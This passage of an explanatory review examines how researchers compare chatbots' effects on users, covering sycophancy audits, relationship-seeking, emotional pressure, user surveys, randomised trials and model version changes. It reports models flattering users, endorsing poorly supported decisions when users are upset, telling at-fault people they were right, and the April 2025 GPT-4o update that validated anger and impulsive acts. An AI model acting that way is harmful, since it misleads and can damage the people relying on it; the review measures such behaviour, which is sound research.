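It is unclear how well people make this adjustment. Conlon and Schwardmann's results are consistent with people making it, but participants in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues didn't notice the slant of agreeable chatbots, so they had no reason to adjust for it.

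Other differences between models can also make the prediction wrong. In Conlon and Schwardmann's trial, people who leaned opposite ways ended up closer together when the ordinary chatbot mentioned more objective facts. If model A is more sycophantic than model B but also supplies more facts, the two effects work against each other. A prediction based on sycophancy alone could then be wrong even about which model leaves its users further apart.

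### Two large audits

Conlon and Schwardmann measured sycophancy in 102 models from 17 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and xAI. They sent each model 60 opening messages from their experiment. In each message, a user described one of the 30 decisions and said which way they were leaning. Another model then counted the points in each reply for and against the user's leaning.

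Each of the 102 models raised more supporting points than opposing ones on average. About 74% were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and all were less sycophantic than the version with the added instruction. The researchers found no trend since 2024. They estimated a fall of 0.24 percentage points a year, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.77).

The scoring has some weaknesses. About 27% of the replies contained no points on either side, and the researchers scored these as 50% supporting, which pulls models' scores towards the middle. Anthropic retired the original scoring model, Claude Sonnet 4, from its API, so the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to score the models added after April 2026. A difference between the two scorers could hide a recent trend or create a false one.

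Conlon and Schwardmann also provide a version of the second step. They compared the 30 tasks under both the ordinary and the more sycophantic instruction. Conversations brought people together less when a larger share of the arguments in the chatbot's first replies supported the user's side. Each extra percentage point went with 0.007 standard deviations less convergence (standard error 0.002). If the same relationship held across models, two models 10 points apart would differ in their effect by 0.07 standard deviations (interval roughly 0.03 to 0.11).

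The researchers suggest that equally sycophantic models would bring people together by similar amounts. That is plausible but goes beyond the evidence, because the 0.007 figure comes from comparing tasks and instructions, and people in the trial talked to only two models, both from OpenAI.

How well a test predicts effects on users also depends on which behaviour it scores. The share of supporting arguments predicted people's choices better than how much the chatbot agreed with them, and flattery was the weakest predictor. A test that scores flattery might therefore rank models by a behaviour that has little effect on decisions.

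The second audit, by Kirk and colleagues, measured relationship-seeking in 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. They collected one reply from each model to each of 100 test prompts, and GPT-4.1 scored the replies on a ten-point scale. Scores rose with release date, by 0.95 points a year (interval 0.69 to 1.20).

Kirk and colleagues scored their steered Llama model on the same prompts, so they could match other models' behaviour to a steering dose. The median model released in 2025 behaved like Llama at a dose of 0.27 (0.21 to 0.39), which is between the unsteered model, at 0, and the dose of 0.5 that produced the most attachment in their trial. In a separate check with 297 people, ratings of how warm, personal and humanlike the model seemed rose steadily with the dose.

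Steering Llama to be more relationship-seeking also made it more sycophantic, so it is a little surprising that one audit found a rise and the other did not. The audits cover different periods and define the behaviours differently, which may explain the contrast. It is also possible that the two behaviours rise together when researchers steer one model but not when companies train new ones. Testers interested in both behaviours should measure each one.

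### Six models and a risky decision

Average scores over many ordinary requests could miss what a model does when a user is upset. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (Shin, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with scripted users about to make a poorly supported decision. In one script, an office worker with about 500 online followers, $75 a month from writing and enough savings for six months plans to quit and write full-time. The user asks whether this is a good choice, then tells the model not to say it won't work.

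The researchers presented the same facts over several messages, either neutrally or with expressions of burnout, loneliness and desperation. Another model scored how strongly the replies encouraged the decision, from 0 to 100. The emotional messages raised the average score from 18.6 to 31.5, but the models varied widely.

| Model | Neutral messages | Emotional messages | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
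| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0 | 47.6 | +22.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.3 | 68.1 | +19.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.2 | 27.9 | +14.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.0 | 21.2 | +13.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 7.1 | 17.5 | +10.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.1 | 6.9 | −3.1 |

The change was statistically significant for every model except Claude Opus 4.8. The lack of significance doesn't by itself show that Opus differs from the other models, but its change was 16.3 points below GPT-5.5's. The published figures give a standard error of about 3.8 for that gap, so the difference in behaviour on these scripts is probably real. It doesn't hold for the whole Claude family, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 became more encouraging when the user was upset.

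The ranking depends on whether a tester measures how much encouragement a model gives upset users or how much their emotion changes it. Gemini 3.1 Pro reacted most to emotion, but Gemini 2.5 Flash gave upset users the most encouragement because it was already encouraging without the emotion. For someone about to quit a job, the total probably matters more than the change.

The scores in each column come from 18 conversations per model, with each of three scripts run six times. Repeating a script shows how much a model's replies vary, but not how the model would respond to a situation outside the three scripts. Technical faults can also change a ranking. In the first round of data collection, some replies from Gemini 3.1 Pro were cut short and some from GPT-5.5 were empty, which made both models look resistant to emotion until Shin and colleagues collected the data again.

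The hidden instructions a company gives a model could matter as much as users' emotions. For *The Supportiveness-Safety Tradeoff in LLM Well-Being Agents* (2026), Lalwani and Salam sent six models 80 invented messages from people with unhealthy habits, such as drinking alone and hiding the bottles. An instruction to be supportive and friendly didn't make the replies detectably less safe. An instruction to strongly validate the user made replies from the Grok, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen models detectably less safe, while the Claude and MiniMax models remained about as safe as before. A test of default behaviour could therefore miss a difference between models that appears once a company adds such an instruction to its product.

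Both studies stop at the first step. Neither measured whether more encouragement leads anyone to quit a job or keep drinking.

### Sycophancy and arguments with other people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, carried out both steps in one study. They first tested 11 models from developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. One set of prompts contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts where the forum had judged the writer to be at fault. On average, the models told these writers they were not at fault 51% of the time.

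The second step was two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In the first, participants imagined themselves in one of these conflicts and read either a sycophantic reply or one that agreed with the forum. In the second, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person a sycophantic or non-sycophantic version of the chatbot.

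After the live conversations, people who had used the sycophantic version felt 1.03 points more in the right on a seven-point scale (0.81 to 1.26). They were also 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising (0.22 to 0.75). Both effects were larger in the imagined conflicts (2.07 and 1.34 points), perhaps because people hold firmer views about their own arguments.

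Conlon and Schwardmann object that the experiments compared two kinds of AI and had no group without AI. The results therefore don't show whether a sycophantic chatbot makes people less willing to apologise than they would be after thinking about the conflict alone, since the other chatbot may have made people more willing. This is a serious objection to the claim that chatbots damage relationships, but it matters less for comparing models, because someone choosing between two chatbots needs to know how their effects differ.

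A bigger problem for comparing models is that participants used two versions of a custom chatbot, not the 11 models from the first step. The sycophantic version approved of users' actions about as often as commercial models do, and the other did so less often. The experiments therefore compared something like a typical commercial chatbot with an unusually critical one.

Two commercial chatbots would probably differ by less than the two versions did. Suppose the two versions differed by 50 percentage points in how often they approved of users' actions, and the two chatbots differed by 10. If the effect were proportional to that difference, the predicted gap in willingness to repair the relationship would be 0.49 × 10/50, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale.

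Cheng and colleagues found that the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person less often and were less likely to consider that person's perspective. This may matter more than the approval in making people less willing to apologise. If so, a model that approves of the user but also explains the other side could do less harm than its sycophancy score implies. The researchers did not test this separately.

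User ratings would be even easier to collect, but they seem to be an unreliable surrogate for a model's effect on users. In the live experiment by Cheng and colleagues, people rated the quality of the sycophantic version's replies 0.46 points higher on a seven-point scale. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful than the ordinary one. Whether users prefer a more sycophantic chatbot may therefore depend on the subject and on how sycophantic the alternative is.

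### Predicting a gap in attachment

The Llama trial by Kirk and colleagues allows a more detailed prediction, because it tested several doses of one behaviour and the audit placed other models on the same scale. Suppose model A behaves like Llama at a dose of 0.4 and model B like Llama at 0.1, two hypothetical doses on either side of the 2025 median.

In the trial, a 6.04-point gap in separation distress corresponded to a dose difference of 1.5. On a straight line, that is 4.03 points per unit of dose, so the predicted gap between A and B would be:

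(0.4 − 0.1) × 4.03 = 1.2 points

Both numbers in this product are uncertain. The p-value for the 6.04-point difference was below 0.001, so its standard error was at most about 1.8, and the standard error of the 4.03 was at most about 1.2. Suppose each model's dose has a standard error of 0.05, which is similar to the uncertainty in the 2025 median. The difference of 0.3 between the doses then has a standard error of about 0.07. For a product of two independent estimates, the standard error is approximately:

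√((0.3 × 1.2)² + (4.03 × 0.07)²) ≈ 0.46

This gives a 95% interval from about 0.3 to 2.1 points. The true uncertainty is larger, because distress followed a curve that peaked at around 0.5. The simplest curve with that peak and the same average gap between the friendly and distant versions is 4.03 × (dose − dose²). The prediction then becomes:

4.03 × ((0.4 − 0.4²) − (0.1 − 0.1²)) = 4.03 × 0.15 ≈ 0.6 points

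Using a simple curve instead of a line therefore changes the prediction by a factor of two. Kirk and colleagues fitted a more lopsided curve, which would probably give a gap somewhat larger than 0.6.

Even this accounts only for errors in measuring the dose and its effect. The dose also changed sycophancy, so users of a model that was warmer but no more sycophantic might become less attached than we would predict from its dose.

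Checking the prediction would require a large, expensive trial. If people's ratings of separation distress had a standard deviation of 30 points, the trial would need about 9,800 people per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1.2-point difference between models.

### Checking surrogates against real people

Bean and colleagues checked two surrogate measures against the results of their medical trial. The first was each model's score on exam-style questions about the same topics as the trial's ten cases. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and case, the model scored higher on the exam questions than people did when they used it for that case. The exam scores were also largely uncorrelated with people's results, so they couldn't be used to predict where people would do well or badly.

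The researchers then replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. The chatbots did better with these simulated patients than with real ones. The simulated results did not reproduce the variation among real people and correlated only weakly with the trial's results.

The exam result provides little evidence about tests of sycophancy or warmth, because exams measure medical knowledge and can't detect the problems in conversation that hindered people in the trial.

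The failure of the simulated patients is more worrying for behavioural tests in general, because many of these tests use invented users. The scripted office worker in the study by Shin and colleagues always states the relevant facts and pushes back in the same words. A real person might leave out the six months of savings, argue with the first warning or stop reading after the first line of encouragement. Two models that respond differently to the script might have similar effects on that person.

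The medical evidence covers only three models, all from 2024. That is too few to show whether a surrogate would rank models correctly, so the 30 combinations mostly show whether it can tell easy cases from hard ones. Better simulations may be possible now.

A stronger check would measure both a behaviour and an outcome for many models. The 2025 persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues came close by linking models' persuasive effects to the number of factual claims they made. But the researchers counted the claims in conversations with the people whose opinions they measured, so they didn't show that a test without participants would have ranked the models the same way.

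To validate such a test, researchers would need to score a set of models and then run a trial with all of them. Even if they could measure each model's effect on people perfectly, they would need about 14 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.7 between scores and effects. With the standard errors typical of these trials, they would need more models or far more people for each one.

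## Why not simply compare the people who use each chatbot?

Surveying each chatbot's users would be much cheaper than running a trial, but it usually can't show how the chatbots affect people, because different people choose different chatbots. Suppose people who choose chatbot A have an average loneliness score of 50 out of 100 before they start using it, and those who choose chatbot B have an average of 42. Each chatbot then makes its users 1 point lonelier. A survey would find averages of 51 and 43, and a journalist might report that A leaves people much lonelier than B, even though both chatbots have the same effect.

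The gap in the survey has two parts:

observed gap = causal difference + pre-existing difference

The causal difference is how much lonelier A's users are than they would have been if they had used B. The pre-existing difference is the gap in loneliness that would remain between the two groups if everyone used B. Here the causal difference is 0 and the pre-existing difference is 8, so the total difference is 8.

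Selection can also hide a real difference. If A made its users 7 points less lonely while B still made its users 1 point lonelier, both groups would end up at 43. The survey would show no gap (0 = −8 + 8), even though A is much better for its users than B would have been. In either case, surveying more people would only measure the misleading gap more precisely.

### Different chatbots, different people

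Different chatbots attract people of different ages and incomes. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) reports a survey of 1,999 American users of AI assistants. People who mainly used Claude were 33 years old on average, compared with 38 for ChatGPT and 42 for Gemini. The research organisation Epoch AI surveyed 2,021 people in the US in March and April 2026. Of the adults who had used Claude in the previous week, 80% lived in households earning at least $100,000 a year, compared with 37% of Meta AI's users and about half of all adults (quoted in beSpacific's *Claude users skew towards higher-income households; Meta towards lower-income*).

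Sometimes an employer or school chooses the chatbot. In Zou's survey, people had bought only 28% of the paid Copilot plans for themselves. When an employer chooses, the user's own preference is no longer a factor, but people whose employers supply Copilot probably have different jobs from people whose employers don't.

Researchers can adjust for age and income, which are easy to measure, but people's reasons for choosing a chatbot are harder to measure. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed 388 people, mostly from online technology communities. They were drawn to ChatGPT by its interface, Claude by the quality of its answers, DeepSeek by word of mouth and Grok by its content policy. Someone who picks a chatbot because it refuses fewer requests may already differ from other users in ways that affect their beliefs or mood.

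Selection could also explain one of Zou's main findings. Among Claude's users, 76% ranked it as one of their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41% of people who knew of it but didn't use it. Zou concludes that people come to trust Claude by using it. But people who already trusted Claude were probably more likely to try it, and those who came to distrust it were more likely to stop using it. A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

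### Heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika

The same problem affects comparisons of mental health. *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 101 ChatGPT users and 101 users of the companion app Replika, all of whom used their chatbot for more than three hours a week. The Replika users were 0.37 standard deviations more depressed and 0.30 standard deviations lonelier, but the difference in loneliness was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests (p = 0.06).

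The groups differed even more in ways that Replika is unlikely to have caused. Replika's users were 39 years old on average, compared with 32 for ChatGPT's. They also had lower household incomes (by 0.60 standard deviations) and less education (by 0.51). The researchers adjusted for demographic differences in further analyses, but they couldn't adjust for anything they hadn't measured. They also surveyed everyone only once, so they don't know how depressed people were before they started using either chatbot.

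Interviews with 15 users of each chatbot suggest that some people had difficulties before they started using the chatbot. One Replika user had a disability that made it hard to leave home, and another was isolated after a divorce. All 15 Replika users described benefits to their mental health. Unhappy people may therefore have sought out Replika and felt better for it, even though its users looked worse than ChatGPT's in the survey.

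The interviews can't establish that either. They included only people who had used their chatbot for at least a month and were still using it heavily, which left out anyone who had tried Replika, felt worse and deleted it.

### Does loneliness come first?

Surveying the same people several times can show which change comes first. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia four times over a year. Of the 2,149 participants, 979 completed all four surveys (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*).

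People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later. This is an example of *reverse causation*, where the supposed outcome influences chatbot use. Increased use also predicted more isolation in the next survey, so the influence seemed to run both ways.

The evidence that loneliness leads to chatbot use is stronger than the evidence for the reverse. Loneliness predicted chatbot use whether it was measured with a single question about isolation or a broader measure of social connection, while chatbot use predicted a worse outcome only on the single question. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution.

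Even the order of events doesn't prove cause. A slowly worsening illness, for example, could lead someone to talk to a chatbot first and cut them off from friends later. Major life events such as breakups and moving house are unlikely to explain the pattern, because they didn't predict more chatbot use in the study.

Folk and Dunn's results suggest a further problem with comparing brands, although they did not do so themselves. A chatbot known for companionship may attract people whose loneliness is already rising. Its users would then look lonelier than a rival's in the first survey and lonelier still in the second, even if the chatbot had no effect. Adjusting for their loneliness in the first survey would not fully solve this.

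Adjusting for something that chatbot use itself causes can also mislead. *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship* (Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025) surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots. The amount of use did not directly predict loneliness in an analysis that included neuroticism, the size of people's social networks and problematic chatbot use. Neuroticism probably came before the chatbot, so adjusting for it makes sense, but problematic use may result from using the chatbot. If long sessions lead to problematic use, which then makes people lonelier, adjusting for problematic use removes part of the effect of long sessions on loneliness.

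### When participants drop out

Long studies also lose participants. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. About a year later, only 439 of them (37.1%) answered a second survey, mainly because about 60% of the original participants were no longer active on Prolific, where the researchers had recruited them.

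However, people with higher well-being were less likely to return, as were those who used chatbots more intensively. This kind of dropout could create a false difference between two chatbots. If chatbot A's unhappiest users stopped answering surveys while chatbot B's kept answering, the average happiness of A's respondents would rise even if nobody's happiness had changed.

Zhang and colleagues used a method called a *Heckman correction*. They first used everyone's answers to the original survey, along with other information such as how many tasks each person had completed on Prolific, to estimate each person's chance of returning. The model gives each person a score *z*, which is higher for people who are more likely to return. From this the researchers calculated:

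λ = φ(z) / Φ(z)

Φ(*z*) is the person's estimated chance of returning, and φ(*z*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *z*. λ is about 0.2 for someone with a 90% chance of returning and about 1.8 for someone with a 10% chance.

A person who was unlikely to return but did so anyway probably had some unmeasured reason, such as more free time or a stronger interest in the subject. A large λ indicates that such reasons had a strong influence. The researchers included λ in their analysis of well-being so that these reasons would be less likely to distort the results.

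This correction works only if the unmeasured influences follow a bell curve. It is also much more reliable when something affects whether people return but has no other connection with their well-being. The number of tasks completed on Prolific might qualify, since it strongly predicted who came back. But people who spend many hours answering online surveys may also spend less time with friends, which would make the correction less reliable. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it can't remove all bias from unmeasured factors.

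In the study, people who continued to use chatbots intensively, for companionship, or to share personal matters tended to have lower well-being at the end of the year. But the same survey measured both this later use and final well-being, so some people may have kept using chatbots because their lives had got worse during the year. The amount of use at the start did not directly predict later well-being.

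### Matching people and comparing changes

Researchers can try to correct for selection by comparing similar people, or by comparing how much each group changes. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did both with public Reddit posts in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*. They identified Replika users by phrases such as "my Replika" and compared them with people who had posted in forums about the voice assistants Alexa and Google Assistant, and with people who had not posted about AI assistants. They used software to score two years of posts from all three groups for signs of loneliness, suicidal thoughts and other outcomes.

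The researchers first used *matching*. They estimated each person's probability of being a Replika user, called a *propensity score*, from their earlier activity, vocabulary and signs of distress. They sorted people into narrow bands by this score, compared Replika users with others in the same band, and averaged the results. They discarded bands with too few people from either group, which left 1,984 Replika users.

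Matching assumes that people with the same score don't differ in any unmeasured way that affects both their choice of chatbot and the outcome. Two people might write similar Reddit posts while one has close friends nearby and the other has none. If people without close friends nearby are more likely to choose Replika, matching won't remove that difference between the groups.

The other method, *difference-in-differences*, allows the groups to start at different levels. It subtracts one group's change from the other's:

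effect = (A after − A before) − (B after − B before)

In the example at the start of this section, A's users went from 50 to 51 and B's from 42 to 43. The calculation gives 1 − 1 = 0, which is correct. The calculation relies on the *parallel trends* assumption, that both groups would have changed by the same amount if they had used the same chatbot or none. If A's users would have become 4 points lonelier anyway, perhaps because many had just gone through a breakup, the calculation would wrongly count those 4 points as an effect of A.

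Yuan and colleagues estimate that signs of loneliness rose by 0.58% among Replika users relative to the voice assistant group and by 0.44% relative to the other group. Signs of suicidal thoughts also rose relative to both. But in the averages they report, loneliness barely changed among Replika users and fell in the other two groups. The conclusion that Replika increased loneliness therefore depends on assuming that its users' loneliness would otherwise have fallen too.

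The researchers checked the parallel trends assumption and judged that the data supported it. But such a check only covers the period before people joined, so it can't rule out something else that changed around the time they joined. This is a concern because many people interviewed for the study said they had first tried a companion chatbot when they were lonely or lacked other support.

The study also counted the "after" period from a person's first post in a Replika forum, but people may have used the app for months before posting. And because it compared Replika with voice assistants rather than with ChatGPT or Claude, it provides little evidence about the choice between today's main assistants.

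### Choices people make after choosing a chatbot

People continue to select themselves into different groups after choosing a product, by deciding which of its models to use, what to discuss, how long to talk and when to quit. In Zou's survey, Claude was the main assistant for 7% of people overall but for 33% of those doing coding tasks. Comparing Claude's users with ChatGPT's would therefore partly mean comparing people who write software with people who don't.

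How much people use a chatbot is just as hard to interpret, because even in the randomised trial by Fang and colleagues, participants chose how much extra time to spend with the chatbot.

Many people also use several chatbots. About 43% of Zou's participants had different main assistants for different tasks, and 82% of the engaged users in Awan and colleagues' survey used at least two. If someone drafts emails with Gemini and discusses a divorce with ChatGPT, it's hard to tell from a survey which one affected their mood.

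People who switch chatbots also complicate the comparison. Built In's *Why Are Millions of Users Leaving ChatGPT for Claude?* describes a wave of users moving to Claude in early 2026. This could change the average mood or politics of both chatbots' users without either chatbot affecting anyone. Even among ChatGPT users, Awan and colleagues found that people whose first AI tool was ChatGPT rated their satisfaction with it 1.34 points higher, on a five-point scale, than people who came to it from a competitor.

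Surveying only current users also misses people who have quit. In the Character.AI study, 108 of the 439 participants who returned had stopped using the app, and lighter users were more likely to have stopped.

### Assigning chatbots at random

Randomly assigning people to chatbots removes, on average, the pre-existing differences between the groups using each one. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) distinguishes the effect of deploying one conversational system rather than another from the effect of having one particular conversation rather than another. The first effect is usually the relevant one for comparing products. If people assigned to chatbot A talk for longer or discuss more personal matters because of how A behaves, that is part of A's effect.

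Researchers therefore need to compare everyone assigned to A with everyone assigned to B. If they compared only people who talked for an hour a day, or only those who kept using their assigned chatbot, they would reintroduce selection bias.

Trials that give people a chatbot for the first time may not show how it affects established users. In Zhao and colleagues' trial of giving up AI, loneliness fell more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but not among those who used it more each day. Length of use wasn't randomly assigned, so this doesn't prove that the effect grows over time, but it is a reason to study existing users directly.

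### Paying people to switch

Researchers could study existing users by paying them to switch chatbots. For example, they could offer a randomly chosen half of a group of ChatGPT users money to use Claude for a month, and pay the other half the same amount to stay with ChatGPT. No published trial seems to have done this with rival assistants, but the method would be similar to paying people to give up AI.

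Suppose 70% of the people asked to switch do so, nobody in the other half switches, and the half asked to switch ends up 0.7 points less lonely on average. The effect on those who switched is then:

0.7 / 0.7 = 1 point less lonely

This assumes that the request affected loneliness only by getting people to switch. Comparing switchers directly with everyone else would be a mistake, because people who agree to switch may differ from those who refuse.

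The result would apply only to people willing to switch for the money. Zhao and colleagues recruited only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, which may have excluded the users most attached to it. Switchers would also lose their saved conversations and have to learn a new product. To separate this disruption from the effect of Claude, researchers could ask a third group to start over with a new ChatGPT account.

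### Using both chatbots in turn

In a *crossover* trial, each person uses both chatbots, one after the other, in a random order. Researchers compare each person's results with the two chatbots, so stable differences between people cancel out and the trial can need far fewer participants. If people's scores in the two periods correlated at 0.8, a crossover trial could detect a difference in loneliness of 0.05 standard deviations with about 1,250 people in total. An ordinary trial using only final scores would need 6,300 per chatbot.

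The weakness of a crossover trial is that A's effects may last into the period when people are using B. A break between the two periods can help, but it's hard to know how long it should be. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, the difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after people were free to use AI again. Someone persuaded by A also can't easily return to the opinion they held before. A crossover trial would therefore suit short-lived outcomes, such as mood after a conversation or performance on separate tasks, better than loneliness or political beliefs.

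### Randomised rollouts

Companies can also compare models by releasing a new one to a random group of customers first. This estimates how the change affects people who already use the product, in ordinary conditions and often with very large samples.

*Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a rollout of this kind at the Chinese company Alibaba. For four weeks in 2024, 2,895 randomly chosen customer service workers could use an AI assistant and 3,045 could not. Together they handled about 2.56 million chats. The trial compared an assistant with no assistant, so it doesn't show how rival models differ. Alibaba also gave the assistant to everyone the day after the trial ended, which left no comparison group for measuring longer-term effects.

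*Selling in the Wild* (2026) comes closer to a comparison of models. From May to September 2026, researchers randomly assigned visitors on 100 shopping and booking websites to groups, two of which got AI sales agents. The two agents ran on different models but had the same chat window, instructions, tools and product information, so a difference between these two groups should come from the model. The experiment estimates the effect of changing the model inside one sales product, which could be quite different from the effect of switching between the ChatGPT and Claude products.

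A developer could use the same method to study loneliness or decisions if it surveyed its users as well as tracking their activity in the app. OpenAI can randomise its customers between two versions of GPT, but it can't assign them to Claude. A service that offers models from several developers could compare them if it assigned each user a model at random and kept everything else the same.

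## Can a comparison outlast the models it tested?

Researchers often publish a ranking of chatbots after most people have moved on to newer models. Chen and colleagues tested the most advanced models available in August 2025, but newer ones appeared so quickly that they ran a second experiment in November. Their paper is dated 11 March 2026, a month after OpenAI removed GPT-5, the newer of the two OpenAI models they tested, from ChatGPT. OpenAI (2026) had announced the removal in January.

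The table shows the delay for three of the trials, using OpenAI's models because all three tested at least one.

| Trial | Data collected | Paper dated | OpenAI models tested | OpenAI models in wide use by then |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bean and colleagues | August to October 2024 | February 2026 | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
| Chen and colleagues, first experiment | August 2025 | March 2026 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 |
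| Chen and colleagues, second experiment | November 2025 | March 2026 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | March 2026 | October 2026 | GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.6 |

Journal review accounts for only part of the delay. Bean and colleagues submitted their paper almost seven months after their last participant took part. The journal accepted it five and a half months later and published it more than three months after that.

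A company can also withdraw a model from general use before a trial of it starts. When Conlon and Schwardmann began their trial on 9 March 2026, OpenAI had already removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for nearly all users, though researchers could still reach it through the API. Anthropic also retired the Claude model they had used to rate sycophancy.

### What can change under one name

A chatbot can change without getting a new name. The most basic change is to the model's *weights*, the numbers it learns in training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within a year of its launch, each involving new post-training. A company can also store the weights less precisely to save computing power, which may alter the replies slightly.

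A company can also change a product without changing the model's weights. It can rewrite the hidden instructions overnight. It can add a memory of past conversations, so that two people who ask the same question get different answers. Safety filters can block some replies, and a *router* can send a message to a different model from the one the user chose.

Routing is a particular problem for mental health research. Kirgis and colleagues report that OpenAI has said it might send sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or to a model that reasons before answering. They found no indication that this happens through the API. A distressed person who picked GPT-4o in ChatGPT might therefore get a reply from GPT-5, while a participant in a trial run through the API would get one from GPT-4o.

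OpenAI describes one of its API labels as pointing to the version of GPT-5 currently used in ChatGPT, but the filters, tools and instructions may still differ between the API and ChatGPT. In the tests by Kirgis and colleagues, GPT-5 behaved less harmfully than GPT-4o both through the API and in the chat window, but the gap was about twice as large through the API.

Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-5's behaviour under this label had reversed between August and October 2025. They were comparing their own results with those of an earlier project, so a difference in method could have produced the reversal. But GPT-4o scored about the same in both rounds, which makes a change in GPT-5 the more likely explanation.

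### What happened when GPT-4o changed

OpenAI began giving ChatGPT users an updated GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company knew something had gone wrong. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions late that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

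Someone who used GPT-4o every day that week could have encountered three versions: the old one, the new one, and the new one with emergency instructions. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance, so researchers running a trial in ChatGPT that week would not have known that their chatbot was about to change.

In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers after users protested, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI removed it again on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Some business and education customers could use it inside customised chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

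These removals were a chance to measure how a change of model affects people, because many users lost the same model on a known date. But nobody seems to have measured the same users' mood, loneliness or decisions before and after. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a comparison of successive GPT models, notes that no published study had tested the claims behind the campaign to save GPT-4o.

Most of the evidence comes from what people posted online. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted about 57,000 posts from the campaign by theme. The largest group, about 30%, concerned people's experiences with GPT-4o and their trust in OpenAI. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who had "cried all morning". *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found that people had also built their work around GPT-4o and felt that GPT-5 was less creative and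 less reliable.

The posts show that some people were upset, but not how many, or whether they were still worse off a month later. Users who preferred GPT-5 or didn't notice the change had less reason to post.

*Large Language Lovers* (2026) comes closer to a before-and-after study. It uses an *interrupted time series*, which extends the trend from before an event and compares it with what happened afterwards. When GPT-5 came out, Reddit discussion of changes to AI companions jumped by 0.85 standard deviations, while creative posts fell by 0.69. These figures measure what people wrote about, not how they felt. If the study measured each topic as a share of all posts, a surge of complaints would also shrink every other topic's share, even if people posted about those topics as often as before.

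OpenAI could have learned more by withdrawing GPT-4o from a random half of its users a month before the rest. Even then, the result would have combined the effect of GPT-5 with the distress of losing a familiar chatbot.

### Do versions differ more than families?

Models from the same family can differ more from each other than their average differs from another family's model. The 2025 experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues that compared two versions of GPT-4o also included GPT-4.5, which moved opinion by 10.5 points. The effects of these three OpenAI models averaged 10.3 points and differed by up to 3.1 points. Grok-3's effect was 1.2 points below that average, and it was the only xAI model tested.

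The three OpenAI results have a standard deviation of 1.6 points. If xAI's versions vary as much as OpenAI's, the standard error of the gap between the families is roughly:

1.6 × √(1/3 + 1/1) ≈ 1.8 points

The 1.2-point gap is smaller than its standard error, so it is weak evidence about which family is more persuasive, even though the best OpenAI model clearly beat Grok-3.

More versions would help much more than more people. Suppose researchers test *k* versions from each of two families and measure each version's effect with a standard error of *s*. The true effects of versions within a family have a standard deviation of τ. The standard error of the gap between the two family averages is then:

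√(2(τ² + s²) / k)

If τ is 1.5 points and *s* is 0.5, the standard error with one version per family is 2.24 points. Recruiting four times as many people for the same two versions halves *s* but lowers the standard error only to 2.15. Using the extra people to test four versions per family instead lowers it to 1.12.

Even so, they would need about ten versions per family to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point gap. Few developers offer that many at once. Someone choosing between two chatbots today can ignore this problem, because they only need to know about those two versions. The problem matters for claims about Claude or GPT in general, since such claims are partly predictions about versions nobody has tested yet.

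The pattern may differ for other outcomes. Conlon and Schwardmann found no clear difference between GPT-4o's and GPT-5.2's effects on people's choices under the ordinary instruction. No trial seems to have tested several versions from each of several developers, so it isn't yet known how often differences within families exceed differences between them.

### What Claude's and Grok's repeated positions show

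Claude came first in both experiments by Chen and colleagues, with a different version each time. This is only weak evidence about the family, because if the order of the four developers were pure luck, whichever came first in August would have a one in four chance of coming first again in November. Other research teams have since found that more Claude versions persuade well, which makes luck less likely. But successive versions probably share much of their training, and the pattern could end if Anthropic changes its methods.

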